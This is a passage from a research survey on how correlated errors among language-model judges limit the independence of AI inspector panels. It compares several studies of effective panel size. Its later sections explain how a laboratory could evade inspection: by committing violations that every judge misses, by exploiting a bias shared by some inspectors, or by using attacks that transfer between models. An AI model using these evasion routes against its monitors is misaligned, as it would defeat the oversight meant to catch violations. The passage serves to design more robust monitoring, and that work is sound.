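Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

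Disagreement among the human annotators about an item explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall from 94%. The models apparently share difficulties that people do not, which makes people promising partners for AI inspectors under Littlewood and Miller's model. Kohli also estimates that panels of human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, a higher figure than for the nine models. This comparison favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so they can never nearly all be wrong about the same item. Kohli also drew ten labels at random from the pool for each item instead of following individual annotators.

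### Two larger comparisons

Two studies from September 2026 differ on how much variety a panel can have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers to a prompt was better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gave 32 models the same kind of sentence task that Kohli used. The table compares all three studies. The correlations for the 32 models are calculated from their effective numbers using the formula.

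| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, three datasets | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

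Hossain and colleagues' ten judges look more independent than Li and colleagues' 32, but they were right only about 63% of the time. They were five small models, each run with two prompts. The three frontier models were right 92% of the time and had a far larger share of their errors in common. Those errors could matter most to a laboratory, because they involve cases that even the strongest inspectors get wrong.

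The two studies also differ on whether weaker judges improve a panel's accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models in the table scored 93.3% without the other judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

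Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members. In all eight tests, they found replacements that increased both accuracy and variety, even though the new models were individually weaker than those they replaced. The accuracy gains were small (0.1 to 1.1 percentage points), and some of the gain may be luck because they chose and scored the panels on the same items. This result and the one from adding a whole group of weak models could both be right, since replacing one or two redundant members is a more careful change.

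Each study also found a reason to distrust a single effective number. Li and colleagues compared the judges with the full spread of human answers instead of one correct label. The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely the panel's mixture of answers matched people's, and to 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how varied their departures from the human answers were.

Hossain and colleagues showed that the effective number can rise while a panel gets worse. They reversed the correct labels on selected cases so that a group of judges with a shared bias toward answers in a certain position would be wrong together. As the share of reversed cases rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of verdicts supported by at least three-quarters of the judges fell from 90% to 79%. The correlation between the judges' votes also fell, and the effective number rose as high as 6.0. Anyone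 who monitored the average correlation might therefore fail to notice a laboratory exploiting a bias shared by only some inspectors.

### From panels to rotation and evasion

The effective number describes how much a panel gains by combining verdicts, so it doesn't apply to rotation, which uses only one judge's verdict per case. On ordinary cases, drawing one of Kohli's nine judges at random would give their average error rate of 32.5%, compared with 28.2% for the best judge.

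When a laboratory can choose its violations, the effectiveness of rotation depends on the largest number of inspectors that miss the same violation, which the average correlation does not measure. Suppose two pools each have four inspectors, each of which misses 10% of violations. In the first pool, all four miss the same 2%, and each misses another 8% alone. In the second, each pair of inspectors shares a different 2%, and each inspector misses another 4% alone. Any two inspectors have 2% in common in both pools, so both have a correlation of 0.11 and an effective number of 3. But a laboratory facing the first pool can choose violations that no inspector catches, while one facing the second will be caught at least half the time.

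A defender should therefore count the cases that every inspector gets wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. If those items were violations, a laboratory that knew which ones they were could commit them without disguise and pass every inspection.

Overlap in ordinary errors is also weak evidence of whether the same disguised violation will fool different models. The five image networks that Liu and colleagues attacked in 2016 shared no ordinary errors on the photographs used, yet attacks on one network usually fooled the others. Models may also share many ordinary errors without being fooled by the same attacks. Language models share many such errors, but the image attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues built in 2024 almost never worked on separately developed models. This second comparison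 is loose because the error and attack results come from different models and tasks.

None of the studies in this section attacked the systems whose errors it measured. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest by comparing their reward models on ordinary answers and on answers selected to score well. A more direct test would take one pool of inspectors, measure the error correlation of every pair on ordinary cases, then build attacks on each inspector and try them on the others. If attacks transferred most often between the pairs with the most similar errors, a defender could reject poor combinations using ordinary cases alone. The test should include attacks built on several inspectors at once, since pools that resist attacks transferred from one model have often failed against those.
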